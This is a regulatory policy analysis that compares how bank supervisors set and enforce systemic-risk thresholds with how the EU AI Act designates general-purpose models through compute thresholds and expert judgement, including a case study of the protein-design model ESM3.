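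How often a provider needs to test depends on how quickly the model is improving and how long safeguards take to put in place. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 60 on some test and gains 2 points a month, and the provider needs two months to add safeguards. To be ready in time, it must begin at a lower score:

testing every six months: 60 − 2 × (6 + 2) = 44

testing every month: 60 − 2 × (1 + 2) = 54

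Frequent testing lets a regulator set the trigger closer to the level of real danger, so fewer harmless models fall under the duties. The calculation works only if progress is steady. One new tool could add 20 points to a model's score at once, so testing before a major change matters more than testing on a fixed schedule. Testing before changes still misses improvements that customers make themselves, so providers also need to monitor how people use their models.

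The largest gap is for models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, where the Commission itself would have to notice that new tools had made a model much more capable. Qualified alerts from the scientific panel could help, but SVB's supervisors also had warnings. In mid-February 2023, Fed staff told the Board that SVB had "significant safety and soundness risks", but Barr's review could not establish what effect such analysis had on SVB's supervision.

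The Fed now requires monthly reports to senior officials on unresolved supervisory concerns. The AI Office could adopt a similar practice, with a deadline after each alert for deciding whether to designate the model.

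## Bank window dressing and the gaming of AI thresholds

Regulators depend on measurements that firms have reasons to influence. One method is window dressing, which means temporarily shrinking a measured quantity around its reporting date. The largest banks have a good opportunity to do this with their G-SIB scores, because most of the score depends on the last day of the bank's financial year.

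### What a bank gains in December

Ten of the score's 13 indicators are year-end balances, which together make up about 87 percent of the score. The other three (payments, underwriting and trading volume) are totals for the whole year, so low activity in December hardly affects them.

Suppose that a bank normally scores 235, which means a capital surcharge of 1.5 percent. It holds 6 percent of the sample's off-exchange derivatives by face value. That indicator therefore scores 600 and, with a weight of one-fifteenth, adds 40 points to the total. If the bank cuts these derivatives by a quarter in December, its score becomes:

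235 − (40 × 0.25) = 225

This score is below the 230 threshold, so the bank's capital surcharge drops from 1.5 to 1 percent. If the bank has €500 billion of risk-weighted assets (assets adjusted for how risky they are), it needs €2.5 billion less capital, even if it builds its derivatives holdings back up in January.

A bank can often make such a cut without changing its exposure to the market. Suppose it has agreed to pay a fixed interest rate on €100 million and to receive the same rate on €90 million. These contracts have a combined face value of €190 million, but one contract for €10 million would carry the same interest-rate risk. Replacing contracts this way is called compression. It is a sensible way to remove redundant contracts, and supervisors would have little reason to complain if the reduction lasted.

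Because the score measures market shares, when one bank temporarily cuts its activity, the scores of all the others rise slightly. This gives competitors a reason to make cuts too. It also puts banks that mainly lend to households and businesses at a disadvantage, since they can't call in mortgages for two weeks to lower their scores.

### Evidence from Europe and the United States

In *Does the G-SIB framework incentivise window-dressing behaviour?* (2018), Behn, Mangiante and colleagues at the European Central Bank estimated quarterly G-SIB scores for 97 euro area banks from 2014 to 2017. In the last quarter of the year, scores fell by an average of 2.3 points at banks that didn't have to report them, and by 11.6 points more than that at the eight G-SIBs. Banks close to a step in the surcharge also made larger cuts.

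Banks with large repo businesses reduced their scores by about 7 points more than other banks did. A repo is a short-term loan in which the borrower sells a security and agrees to buy it back. Many repos last only one night, so a bank can let them lapse at the end of December. A repo with a foreign bank can count towards size, interconnectedness and cross-border activity, so ending it lowers several indicators at once.

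Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik (2021) studied 166 EU banks up to early 2020 in *Is window dressing by banks systemically important?*, a paper for the Bank for International Settlements. G-SIBs' scores fell by nearly 20 points, 12 points more than those of other banks that reported data for the assessment. Some fell by more than 70 points. Loans to other financial firms and deposits from them changed most, followed by derivatives, while Level 3 assets barely changed. G-SIBs with relatively little capital made much larger cuts than the rest.

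Garcia and colleagues estimate that 13 banks would have faced a higher surcharge in at least one year if their scores had not fallen at year-end. Three of these banks would have joined the G-SIB list. The capital saved came to about €31 billion a year. The number of banks is uncertain because the study had no quarterly data for banks outside the EU. If those banks also shrank in December, the EU banks' market shares fell by less than estimated. The number dropped to nine when Garcia and colleagues approximated the year-end scores in the same way as those for other quarters, and to five when they also assumed that the sample's totals shrank by 15 percent in the last quarter. Five would still be a serious problem, because the list has only about 30 banks.

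US banks rely more on a single indicator, their derivatives. *How Do Global Systemically Important Banks Lower Capital Surcharges?* (Berry, Khan and Rezende, 2021) compared the eight US G-SIBs with 19 other large banks. In the fourth quarter, the G-SIBs' derivatives fell by 12 percent more than the other banks' did, but no other indicator showed a statistically significant fall. Under the method that in practice determines US surcharges, the G-SIBs' overall scores fell by about 4 percent relative to the other banks', which would be enough to take a bank from 550 points to below the surcharge threshold at 530.

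An earlier version, *How Do U.S. Global Systemically Important Banks Lower Their Capital Surcharges?* (Berry, Khan and Rezende, 2020), used data on interest-rate contracts going back to 1996. After the surcharge began in 2016, G-SIBs' swaps fell by about 10 percent in the fourth quarter relative to other banks', and their forward contracts fell by about 24 percent. The long history lets the comparison exclude seasonal habits that predate the surcharge.

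### Other explanations for the December dip

Banks could shrink in December for other reasons. Their customers may want to hold more cash over the holidays. Bank levies, stress tests, contributions to the EU's fund for failing banks and several other capital rules also use year-end figures. G-SIBs differ from smaller banks in many ways, so they might respond more strongly to any of these.

*Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework* (Naylor, Corrias and Welz, 2024), a study for the Basel Committee, deals with this problem by comparing banks according to how close they are to a step in the surcharge. It uses confidential data on 70 banks from 2010 to 2022. Fifteen were usually no more than 40 points below a step, where a small rise in the score is most expensive. The other 55 were above a step or further below one.

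Before 2016, both groups reduced their derivatives by about 5 percent at year-end. Afterwards, the 55 banks' cuts stayed about the same, while the 15 banks' average cut grew to more than 20 percent in 2019. After controlling for size, business model, capital and country, Naylor and colleagues attribute 8 percentage points of the 15 banks' cuts to the G-SIB rules. They estimate that this amounts to about €30 trillion of face value a year, roughly half of the total year-end fall.

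Any other explanation would have to begin around 2016 and affect banks just below a step much more than others. Holidays and levies do not fit. But Naylor and colleagues chose the 40-point range after seeing where the largest cuts were, and the effect is no longer statistically significant if the group also includes banks up to 15 or 25 points above a step. This may be because supervisors can move a bank back up if it dips just below a step, so a bank that starts above one has less to gain. The difference between the groups was also not significant in 2020 or 2021.

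The €30 trillion estimate is probably a little high. As printed, the study's main formula adds the fall relative to the quarter before year-end to the fall relative to the quarter after, so a bank that dips from 100 to 90 and returns to 100 would show a fall of 20 percent. Three alternative measures in the paper avoid this doubling and give effects of 6 to 8 points, or about €21 trillion to €28 trillion. The evidence on repos is weaker, partly because quarterly data are a crude way to study overnight loans.

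The banking industry has not fully accepted the diagnosis. The trade body GFMA, in a joint response to the Basel Committee, referred to "perceived" window dressing. In Federal Reserve research, Migueis and Peirce (2025) also found only limited evidence that G-SIBs manage their activities to avoid higher surcharges. But they examined whether the surcharge made banks' activities less risky, and banks near the threshold for a higher surcharge could make temporary cuts every December without reducing their underlying risk. If banks do window-dress and this research is also right, the surcharge has changed banks' measurements more than their riskiness.

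### Averaging over the year

In March 2024 the Basel Committee proposed replacing year-end balances with averages over the year. It preferred daily averages but also asked for comments on month-end and quarter-end ones. Each bank would calculate its own averages and still report once a year.

The choice of frequency matters. Suppose a bank's score is 235 all year, except for ten of its 250 business days around year-end, when it is 70 points lower. Some banks in the study by Garcia and colleagues made reductions of that size.

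| Data used | Score | Surcharge |
|---|---|---|
| Year-end only | 165 | 1% |
| Average of four quarter-ends | 217.5 | 1% |
| Average of 12 month-ends | 229.2 | 1% |
| Daily average | 232.2 | 1.5% |

Only the daily average keeps this bank in its usual category. To lower that average by much, the bank would have to stay smaller for months, which is what the surcharge is supposed to encourage.

There is good evidence from other rules that averaging reduces window dressing. Naylor and colleagues cite research on the leverage ratio, which compares a bank's capital with its total exposures. EU banks could calculate it from quarter-end positions, while some other countries required daily averages. EU banks withdrew from repo markets at quarter-end much more than their foreign competitors did. Berry and colleagues found no fourth-quarter drop in the two US indicators that already used averages, but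 this is weaker evidence because most of the indicators without averages did not drop significantly either.

Daily figures are expensive to produce, especially for assets with no market price. The Basel Committee is therefore considering averages of less frequent figures for some indicators and for less important banks. It warns that such exceptions could lead banks to focus their window dressing on the indicators that remain easiest to adjust.

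The proposal would take full effect on 1 January 2027, after a trial year in which banks reported both kinds of figure. But the Basel Committee lists the consultation only as closed and does not appear to have issued a final standard. It announced no change to the method when it approved the previous year's G-SIB results in October 2025 (Basel Committee 2025). The delay harms banks' customers as well as supervisors. Naylor and colleagues cite an estimate that EU banks' repo volumes fall by 25 percent at year-end, which makes short-term funding harder to find.

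### Why compute is different

An AI developer cannot window-dress training compute. Once it has used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model, it cannot lower the total. The duties the EU places on developers also begin when the total passes the threshold, so there is no reporting date to prepare for.

Some other AI indicators are more like bank balances. A provider could reduce its number of registered business users, an indicator in Annex XIII of the AI Act, by closing dormant accounts before a count, so an average over the year would be more reliable. California's revenue test already uses a full year's total, although companies have some choice about when to record a sale.

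The closest equivalent to a bank just below a step is a developer that plans a training run slightly above a compute threshold and then shrinks it to fall below. How much progress the developer loses depends on how far above the threshold the original plan was. Suppose again that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given capability every year. A developer that cut a run from 1.2 × 10^25 to 0.98 × 10^25 FLOP would lose about three and a half months of progress. One that had planned to use 5 × 10^25 would lose more than two years, which no leading laboratory would accept just to avoid some safety duties.

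The temptation to game the threshold is probably strongest for a company about to cross it for the first time. A company that already has a model above the threshold has less to gain, because it already needs a safety team, a framework and strong security.

### What counts towards the EU's threshold

The Commission counts compute from every stage of training, including training after release, so a developer gains little by moving work from one stage to another. It also counts training by anyone acting on the provider's behalf, so hiring a contractor does not reset the total.

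The compute used to generate synthetic data does not count toward a model's total if anyone can download the data. One practical reason is that a developer using such data often cannot know how much compute went into generating it. But as a result, two equally capable models can have different totals. In the earlier example, generating a trillion tokens took about 8 × 10^23 FLOP. If the rest of a model's training used 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP, generating that data privately would bring the total to 1.02 × 10^25, above the threshold, while using public data would leave it below.

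The permitted error of 30 percent creates more room for dispute. A provider near the threshold could always choose the lowest figure it can defend. A single low estimate wouldn't show that a provider was doing this, but honest errors should sometimes be too high and sometimes too low. If a company's estimates before training were too low for ten models in a row, the AI Office would have good reason to examine its method, because the chance of that is about one in a thousand if errors are honest and equally likely to be high or low.

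### The one-third test for modified models

The one-third test for companies that modify someone else's model is only indicative. If the company can neither find out nor estimate the original model's training compute, it instead compares the compute used for its modification with a third of the relevant threshold. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk, and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for other general-purpose models.

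The test spares the many businesses that make small changes to a model for their own customers, but it allows bigger changes to larger models. If training the original model took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, another company could add up to about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP without meeting the test, which is 17 times the amount at which a new model would be presumed to have systemic risk. A company that did not know the original figure would meet the test at one-fiftieth of that 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP.

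The test also treats identical training differently depending on who does it. Suppose a model was trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and then receives another 2 × 10^24. If the original provider does the extra training, the total of 1.1 × 10^25 triggers a duty to notify the Commission. If an unrelated company does it, the addition is 22 percent of the original compute, so on a literal reading that company does not count as a provider.

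These gaps could matter even if nobody tries to exploit them. Fine-tuning can change a model considerably with very little compute, so a test based on compute will miss most of the important modifications. A better test is whether a modification gives the model a dangerous ability or removes a safeguard. The Commission could keep the one-third test as the ordinary rule but always require a new assessment for a short list of changes, such as removing protections against help with biological weapons.

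### Are models clustering below the thresholds?

There appears to be no public evidence that developers are holding models just below 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's data include one model a little below 10^25 and another a little above it, but two models are too few to show a pattern. Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP, but this isn't evidence of avoidance either, since some used much less and the company wants a lower threshold.

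The public data could hardly reveal clustering if it existed, so the lack of evidence is not very reassuring. With an average error, Epoch AI's benchmark-based estimates could place a model that used 9 × 10^24 FLOP anywhere from 4 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^25, which would hide any gap around the threshold. Some of Naylor and colleagues' results on banks were uncertain even though they had more than 500 observations from confidential records.

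The AI Office could run a better test if it collected exact training compute figures from developers, including for models below the threshold. If developers are avoiding the threshold, unusually many models should fall just below 10^25 FLOP and unusually few just above it. This pattern should have begun after EU legislators agreed on the threshold in December 2023, and it should be weaker among developers that do not sell in Europe. A similar pattern should not appear around arbitrary figures such as 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

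Unlike avoidance, better efficiency would reduce the compute developers need for a given ability throughout the range, including far from any threshold and in countries without one. Many cases would be mixed, because a company might adopt an efficient method for commercial reasons and then choose the exact size of its training run with the law in mind. Plans that changed after legal advice would be better evidence of avoidance than the final amount of compute.

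The distinction between avoidance and efficiency matters mainly for choosing a remedy. If developers are avoiding the rule, the Commission can close the loopholes they use. If they have become more efficient, stricter counting will not help, and the Commission needs a lower threshold or a test of capabilities.

### Making thresholds harder to game

An anti-avoidance clause allows a regulator to disregard arrangements whose purpose is to escape a rule. The EU's Digital Markets Act has one that bars large platforms from splitting up their services to stay below its thresholds. A similar clause for AI would help stop related companies from dividing work artificially. It would do little about training runs that stop just short of a threshold, because a developer can nearly always give a technical or financial reason for a smaller run. The Commission's power to designate a model below the threshold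 is more useful against such runs, since it does not require proof of motive.

Adding up compute across related models is harder to get right. Treating companies in the same group as one provider seems clearly sensible, and the EU's rule for critical technology suppliers already combines a group's services. But if the Commission also added a large model's compute to that of every small model distilled from it, a developer with one model of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP and ten small descendants would have 11 models classified as having systemic risk, most of them probably harmless. A better rule would make providers name the larger model and give any descendant near the frontier a short capability test.

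Audits would help with disputes about counting. An auditor could compare an estimate based on the model's design and training data with one based on the use of chips. Suppose that a provider reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP, but cloud records show 10,000 A100 chips running for 20 weeks at 40 percent of their rated speed:

10,000 × 20 × (1.9 × 10^20) × 0.4 = 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP

The provider may have used the difference to train other models, but it should be able to show which ones. The AI Office has too few staff to check this for every model, so it should focus on those reported at between about 7 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. With an error of 30 percent, a model in roughly that range could actually be over the threshold.

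Averaging several indicators gives limited protection against gaming, because a firm can lower its score by changing only the indicator that is easiest to change. The G-SIB score has 13 indicators, yet US banks lowered their scores mainly through one with a weight of less than 7 percent. If exceeding any one of several limits is enough for designation, a firm has to stay below all of them. Under that rule, an AI developer could not avoid designation by keeping its compute low if its model did well enough on the regulator's own capability tests.

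Regulators can also reduce the reward for staying below a threshold. The bank in the first example saved €2.5 billion because the surcharge rises in steps of half a percentage point. If it rose by 0.005 percentage points for each point of the score instead, the same December cut would save only €250 million. A first filter well below 10^25 FLOP would similarly reduce the reward in the EU, because a developer that stayed just below the threshold for the full duties would still have to show the AI Office what its model could do.

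## ESM3 and designation by expert judgement

The Commission has not yet announced any decision that a model below 10^25 FLOP is equivalent to the most advanced ones, so the best example to examine is a proposed one. ESM3 is a family of protein-design models from EvolutionaryScale. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue that the EU should apply its systemic-risk duties to ESM3 because it could make biological weapons easier to develop. They also conclude that the AI Act, as the Commission currently reads it, does not apply these duties to ESM3.

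### What ESM3 does

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. ESM3 works with the chain, the shape and the function together. A user supplies part of this information, such as a fragment of the chain and keywords for the desired function, and the model fills in the rest. Researchers can then compare thousands of variants on a computer before making any in a laboratory.

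The three models have 1.4 billion, 7 billion and 98 billion parameters. Anyone can download the smallest, while EvolutionaryScale offers the other two only through an online service with safety filters. Qureshi and colleagues focus on the smallest because an attacker could easily copy it and run it privately.

They report that this version used 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP and 771 billion tokens, but the two figures don't fit together. The usual formula gives:

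6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (7.71 × 10^11) ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP

The smallest model would have needed about 165 passes through its data to reach the reported figure. The largest would have needed only two or three, so the figure is almost certainly for the largest model. This weakens the legal case for the downloadable version, which probably falls below even the 10^23 FLOP threshold in the Commission's rough test for general-purpose models.

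### Is ESM3 a general-purpose model?

The Commission can designate ESM3 only if it is a general-purpose model. Under Article 3(63), such a model must display "significant generality", perform many distinct tasks and fit into other products. ESM3 easily meets the last requirement, since other software can use its output to screen mutations or pick candidates for laboratory tests.

The best argument that ESM3 is general comes from Recital 98, in the Act's explanatory introduction. According to the recital, a model with at least a billion parameters should count as general if its developer trained it on a large amount of data by self-supervision, in which the model learns by predicting parts of the data. Even the smallest ESM3 appears to qualify. Qureshi and colleagues add that ESM3 performs distinct tasks, including inventing new sequences, predicting structures, finding a sequence that will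 fold into a given structure, and labelling a protein's function.

Under the Commission's guidelines, however, ESM3 probably falls outside the rule. Their rough test depends on language because, in the Commission's view, language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason. ESM3 does none of this in human language. The guidelines also give models of physical systems as an example of what the rule excludes.

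The European Commission seems to have the better argument. All of ESM3's tasks concern proteins, and if size and training method were enough, a large weather model could be general-purpose too. But the guidelines do not bind the courts, and the Commission accepts that a model below its compute figure can still be general-purpose. The Commission could adopt a broader test for models that perform many tasks within one field, but it would then have to explain why protein design is a broad enough field and weather forecasting is not.

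### ESM3 and the Annex XIII criteria

If the Commission did accept ESM3 as general-purpose, it would turn to the seven criteria in Annex XIII.

| Criterion | Evidence on ESM3 | Support for designation |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.4 to 98 billion | Weak; Meta's largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion |
| Training data | 771 billion tokens | Weak; about a twentieth of Llama 3's |
| Training compute | About 10^24 FLOP for the largest version | Weak; about a ninth of the threshold |
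| Inputs and outputs | Biological sequences, which the Annex gives as an example | Strong |
| Evaluations of capability | Peer-reviewed work presents it as a frontier model for protein design | Mixed; this does not measure help to an attacker |
| Business users | Qureshi and colleagues give no figure | Unknown |
| End-users | Qureshi and colleagues give no figure | Unknown |

The missing user figures do not rule out designation, because the Commission may rely on a model's capabilities instead of its impact. The Act's definition of systemic risk covers foreseeable harm to public health as an alternative to wide reach, so a model with 200 users could qualify if one of them could use it to start an epidemic.

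It is less clear whether one strong criterion can outweigh three weak ones. Carey (2025) points out in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act gives the criteria no weights and does not make clear whether the Commission must consider all of them or can choose among them. A leading chatbot is also far more capable than ESM3 in most respects, so ESM3 is "equivalent" to it only if matching the best models in one dangerous ability is enough. That reading would be sensible, since an attacker may need only one ability, but no court has endorsed it.

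### How much could it help an attacker?

Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. This matters even if no single step becomes easy. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has an independent 50 percent chance of completing each step, and that a model raises the chance to 60 percent for four of them:

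without the model: 0.5^7 ≈ 0.8%

with the model: 0.6^4 × 0.5^3 ≈ 1.6%

The attacker's chance of success doubles. But an attacker without a laboratory cannot make the agent, so the chance is zero in both cases.

The evidence on ESM3 is weaker than the example might suggest. Qureshi and colleagues based their ratings on the model's documentation and their own judgement, using categories such as "realistic possibility". They did not measure whether anyone performed better with the model. They acknowledge that their chain combines practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials and avoiding detection, into a single step. They also cite researchers who think current biological tools are unlikely to add much to real-world risk, and others who expect AI to help attackers considerably.

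This justifies testing ESM3, but not yet designating it. A useful test would give biologists harmless design tasks and compare those who use ESM3 with those who use older tools. It should also show whether the larger models help much more than the one anyone can download.

Designation might also achieve little for the smallest model, the version that causes most concern, because copies are already in circulation and EvolutionaryScale cannot recall them. It could further restrict access to the larger models, but because ESM3 dates from 2024, the Act's transition period would probably give the company until August 2027 to comply.

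Qureshi and colleagues want the Commission to designate ESM3 under a broader reading of the Act and to revise its guidelines. They also consider amending the Act so that a model could count as presenting systemic risk without being general-purpose. An amendment would take longer, but it is the sounder solution because the Commission would not have to stretch the meaning of "general". It would also help with other biological models that may fall into the same gap, such as AlphaFold and RFdiffusion.

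### The two routes to a Commission decision

The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. The European Commission's *Article 90* allows the panel to issue an alert when it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for classification in Article 51.

Paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 52*, which covers designation, refers only to alerts about a concrete risk, although an alert about classification would seem the more natural basis. This should matter little in practice, because the Commission can respond to any alert by acting on its own initiative. To avoid a dispute, the panel could cite both grounds in an alert whenever the evidence supports them.

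*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out how the panel works. Members serve renewable two-year terms. At least four-fifths must be nationals of EU countries or of Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, and none of these countries may have more than three members. Members cannot work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and the European Commission publishes their declarations of interest. Cassidy Nelson, a biosecurity researcher who co-wrote a study of attack chains that Qureshi and colleagues use, is one of the current members.

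An alert requires a simple majority of all members, currently 31 of 60, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The alert must include reasons, the relevant facts and a contact at the provider. If members need confidential information first, a third of the panel can authorise a request for it, but the AI Office may refuse.

Once it has a complete alert, the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to request information, evaluate the model or ask the provider to take measures. If it decides against all three, it must close the alert. This short period does not begin until the Office has any extra information it asks for, and no deadline applies to designation itself. The regulation requires the Office to give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for information, but not when it closes an alert.

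The panel does not appear to have issued an alert yet. Bertuzzi reported in July 2025 that the European Commission planned to rely on alerts during the year before it gained its full enforcement powers, but the Commission did not appoint the panel until 1 June 2026, two months before that year ended. The panel has since discussed incidents in which companies lost control of models. According to the Commission, the panel was still working out at its November meeting what its work on biological and other weapons would cover.

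### Judgement as an exception to a score

Bank supervisors use judgement much more narrowly. The Basel Committee's rule lets them change the result of a G-SIB score, including by adding a bank below the 130-point cut-off, but only in exceptional cases. They must base the change on how much damage the bank's failure would do, not on how likely it is to fail, and support it with documented, verifiable evidence. National supervisors can propose a change for their own banks, but they must also persuade colleagues from other countries.

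These limits work because the score already gives a reasonable result for most banks. Supervisors only have to explain why a particular bank is unusual. State Street would not have needed an override, since the score already reflected how hard the bank would be to replace.

The Commission has no comparable score for models below its threshold. If it applied the same "exceptional" standard, it might reject a good case because several models presented the same risk. Basel's rules on evidence would suit the Commission better than Basel's rarity requirement. For ESM3, the Commission would publish the test results and the calculation of compute, as far as confidentiality and security allow, and explain why the model's protein-design abilities matter more than its modest size.

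### Judgement in place of a score

The US Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) designates companies case by case. Section 113 of the Dodd-Frank Act lets it designate a company because of possible "material financial distress" or because of the company's activities. If it relies on activities, it doesn't have to show that the company might become financially distressed.

The Council's 2012 rule and guidance created three stages of review. Staff first looked for companies with at least $50 billion of assets that also crossed one of five other thresholds, such as $20 billion of debt. These thresholds only selected companies for further review. Staff then examined information from public sources and other regulators, and finally asked the remaining companies for their own data. FSOC's *Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Determinations* (2023) notes that the Council supplemented its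 procedures in 2015, which gave companies earlier notice that they were under review.

After the final stage, the Council votes on a proposed designation, offers the company a hearing and votes again. With all ten voting members in office, a designation needs seven votes. The Treasury Secretary, a member of the president's cabinet who chairs the Council, must be among the seven and can therefore block any designation.

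The approach has changed with the government. In 2019, under President Trump, the Council removed the numerical first stage, leaving two stages of review. It also decided to try an "activities-based approach" first, which means dealing with a risky practice at every firm that engages in it instead of singling out one company. Before designating a company, the Council would weigh the costs against the benefits and assess the company's likelihood of distress. In 2023, under President Biden, it kept the two stages but dropped the other 2019 requirements.

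In March 2026 the Council proposed to restore most of the 2019 approach. According to Sullivan & Cromwell (2026), the Council would designate a company only if an activities-based approach could not, or did not, deal with the risk adequately. It would also consider obstacles to economic growth and economic security for the first time. In *Back to the Future* (2026), Debevoise expects the change to reduce the threat of designation. The Investment Company Institute, which represents the investment fund industry, welcomed the proposal in *FSOC Moves Toward More Tailored Systemic Risk Framework* (2026) and urged the Senate to pass a bill on the same subject.

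A cost-benefit test sounds reasonable but is very hard to apply to rare disasters. If designation costs $200 million a year and might prevent a crisis costing $500 billion, it is worthwhile if it reduces the annual chance of that crisis by more than:

$200 million ÷ $500 billion = 0.04%

Nobody can estimate the effect of supervision that precisely. The same difficulty would arise for a model that slightly increased the chance of an epidemic. A regulator can compare the likely costs with a range of plausible benefits, but requiring it to prove that the benefits exceed the costs would prevent it from acting in most such cases.

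The proposal's supporters have a stronger argument when they question whether designation would help at all. Jonathan Gould, the Comptroller of the Currency, who had worked on MetLife's challenge to its own designation, defended the proposal partly on this ground. He said the Council should ask whether bank-like regulation would reduce the risks a company poses, according to American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*. That is also the right question to ask about the downloadable version of ESM3.

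An activities-based approach may suit protein design better than designation. Companies that make DNA to order could screen every order for dangerous sequences, whichever model the customer had used. Many attackers would find it hard to avoid ordering DNA, and regulators would not have to examine each model. Screening would not stop someone who could make the DNA without such a company, so it would work best alongside controls on the most capable models.

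### The record of case-by-case designation

The Council made its first designations under Section 113 in July 2013, three years after Congress gave it the power. By December 2014 it had designated four companies: AIG, GE Capital, Prudential and MetLife. None of them is still designated, and the Council has not designated any others since.

Few companies may have been suitable for designation, and some may have become safer to avoid it, so the small number of designations does not prove that the Council was too cautious. But the 2023 guidance made designation easier and still led to none, so the formal requirements were not the only obstacle. One likely reason is that officials have little incentive to begin a case late in a president's term, since it can take more than a year to build and a new government can abandon it.

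Slow designation would be an even greater problem for AI models. A large insurer's business usually changes little during a year of review, but a developer may replace its model several times in that period. If the developer has released the weights, a late decision cannot undo the release.

Judgement also makes it harder for companies to plan. Carey argues that flexible rules like these increase uncertainty because they put off the real decision about which risks count. This is a fair criticism of Annex XIII, but the problem is less serious for designation than for an automatic duty. A provider below the threshold takes on the extra duties only after the Commission designates its model, so it does not have to guess in advance whether they apply.

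### Making the power usable

The most useful change would be a deadline for designation. The Commission could commit to deciding within, say, four months of an alert, with an extension if a provider withheld information. It could also publish a short explanation when it closed an alert without acting, leaving out details that would help an attacker. Outsiders could then tell whether the panel's evidence was weak or the AI Office had lacked time to consider it. Stan reported in July that the office had 36 staff, so lack of time is a real possibility.

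The panel's independence also needs more protection. The Commission appoints its members and decides whether to renew them, so experts who want to stay have some reason not to embarrass it. A single term of four or five years would reduce that pressure. A lower voting requirement would also make alerts easier to raise, because few members specialise in biology and they must now persuade 31 people before the AI Office has to respond. An alert imposes no duties on the provider, so the support of a third of the members should be enough.

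Good judgement also depends on reliable facts. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that several civil society groups have urged EU leaders to build the capacity to verify what providers say about compute and evaluation results. If the Commission had relied on the published figure for the smallest ESM3 model, for example, it would have overstated that model's compute more than a hundredfold, and the provider could have used the error to challenge the whole decision.

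Finally, if the Commission wanted to designate several biological models for similar reasons, it would be fairer to ask legislators for a separate category with its own threshold than to keep relying on judgement. The United States briefly had such a category under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which set a reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. This was a thousandth of the order's general threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The largest ESM3 model used about ten times the biological threshold, but the downloadable version probably used less than a tenth of the threshold, so even this category would have needed room for judgement.

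## GE Capital and the ways out of designation

FSOC designated four companies. MetLife challenged its designation in court, while FSOC itself released GE Capital in 2016, AIG in 2017 and Prudential in 2018. GE Capital had cut its assets by more than half by the time it was released, but Prudential had grown. The EU's rule for AI models also provides ways out of designation, though a model cannot shrink as a company can.

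### What GE Capital changed

GE Capital was the finance arm of the industrial group General Electric (GE). When FSOC designated it in July 2013, it lent to 57 million US consumers and was the largest issuer of US commercial paper, a form of short-term borrowing by companies. It had $43 billion of this paper outstanding.

In explaining the release, the Financial Stability Oversight Council (2016) recalled why this had worried it. Money market funds, which try to keep each share worth exactly one dollar, held much of the paper. If GE Capital got into trouble, shares in some funds could fall below a dollar, and investors might then pull out of other funds too. Large banks that borrow in the same market would then find it harder to raise money. GE Capital might also have to sell assets quickly, which would lower the value of similar assets at other firms.

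In April 2015 GE announced that it would sell most of GE Capital. By the time GE Capital was released from designation, it had shed about $272 billion of assets since 2012. These included $99 billion of commercial lending and leasing and the $87 billion consumer-credit company Synchrony, which GE floated on the stock market. GE Capital gave up all its US deposits and cut its short-term funding from $98 billion to $14 billion. By the end of 2015, no money market fund held its paper.

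One way to see the effect is to compare its most liquid assets with its short-term funding plus the long-term debt due within a year (in billions of dollars):

end of 2012: 57 ÷ (98 + 44) ≈ 40%

early 2016: 77 ÷ (14 + 43) ≈ 135%

GE Capital could now survive a year without new lenders, at least on paper. It was still complex and a leading aircraft lessor, and part of its risk had only moved to GE, which had taken over or guaranteed most of GE Capital's debt. GE Capital had also replaced its credit lines from 54 financial institutions with one from GE, which could draw on 44 institutions. These arrangements protected GE Capital's lenders unless GE got into trouble at the same time.

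The Council voted to release GE Capital less than three months after the company asked. The vote was unanimous, according to FindKnowDo's *FSOC Rescinds "Systemically Important" Designation of GE Capital*. Staff had been discussing GE Capital's plans with the company since early 2015, which probably explains the speed.

### The disputed release of AIG

The next two releases followed much less restructuring.

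| | GE Capital | AIG | Prudential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets at the end of 2012 | $549 billion | $549 billion | $709 billion |
| Latest assets before release | $265 billion | $498 billion | $832 billion |
| Change | −52% | −9% | +17% |
| Vote | Unanimous | 6 to 3, one member recused | Unanimous |

The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) is supposed to focus its yearly reviews on material changes at the company or in its markets. It kept AIG's designation in the 2014 and 2015 reviews. By 2017, according to FSOC, AIG had cut its debt by 58 percent since 2012 and sold its aircraft-leasing and mortgage-insurance businesses. But FSOC had also changed its analysis. In 2013 it had feared that worried customers would cash in their life insurance and annuities despite the penalties, forcing AIG to sell bonds quickly. In 2017 it reexamined customers' incentives and their behavior in past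 failures, and concluded that the sales would probably be smaller.

The Financial Stability Oversight Council published several members' reasons for their votes. Christopher Giancarlo, who chaired the derivatives regulator, said AIG's securities-lending liabilities had fallen from $8.2 billion to $2.4 billion since 2012 and its net derivatives liabilities had halved. Martin Gruenberg, chairman of the FDIC, replied that customers could still withdraw as much money as before, and objected that the new analysis relied on failures of much smaller insurers in calmer times. Richard Cordray, head of the consumer finance regulator, contrasted AIG with GE Capital, which had shrunk deliberately. He said AIG had shrunk because its business model "blew up", and mostly before it was designated.

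Giancarlo and Gruenberg described different risks. The trading business that nearly destroyed AIG in 2008 had become much less important, but the Council's argument about customer withdrawals depended mainly on a new estimate.

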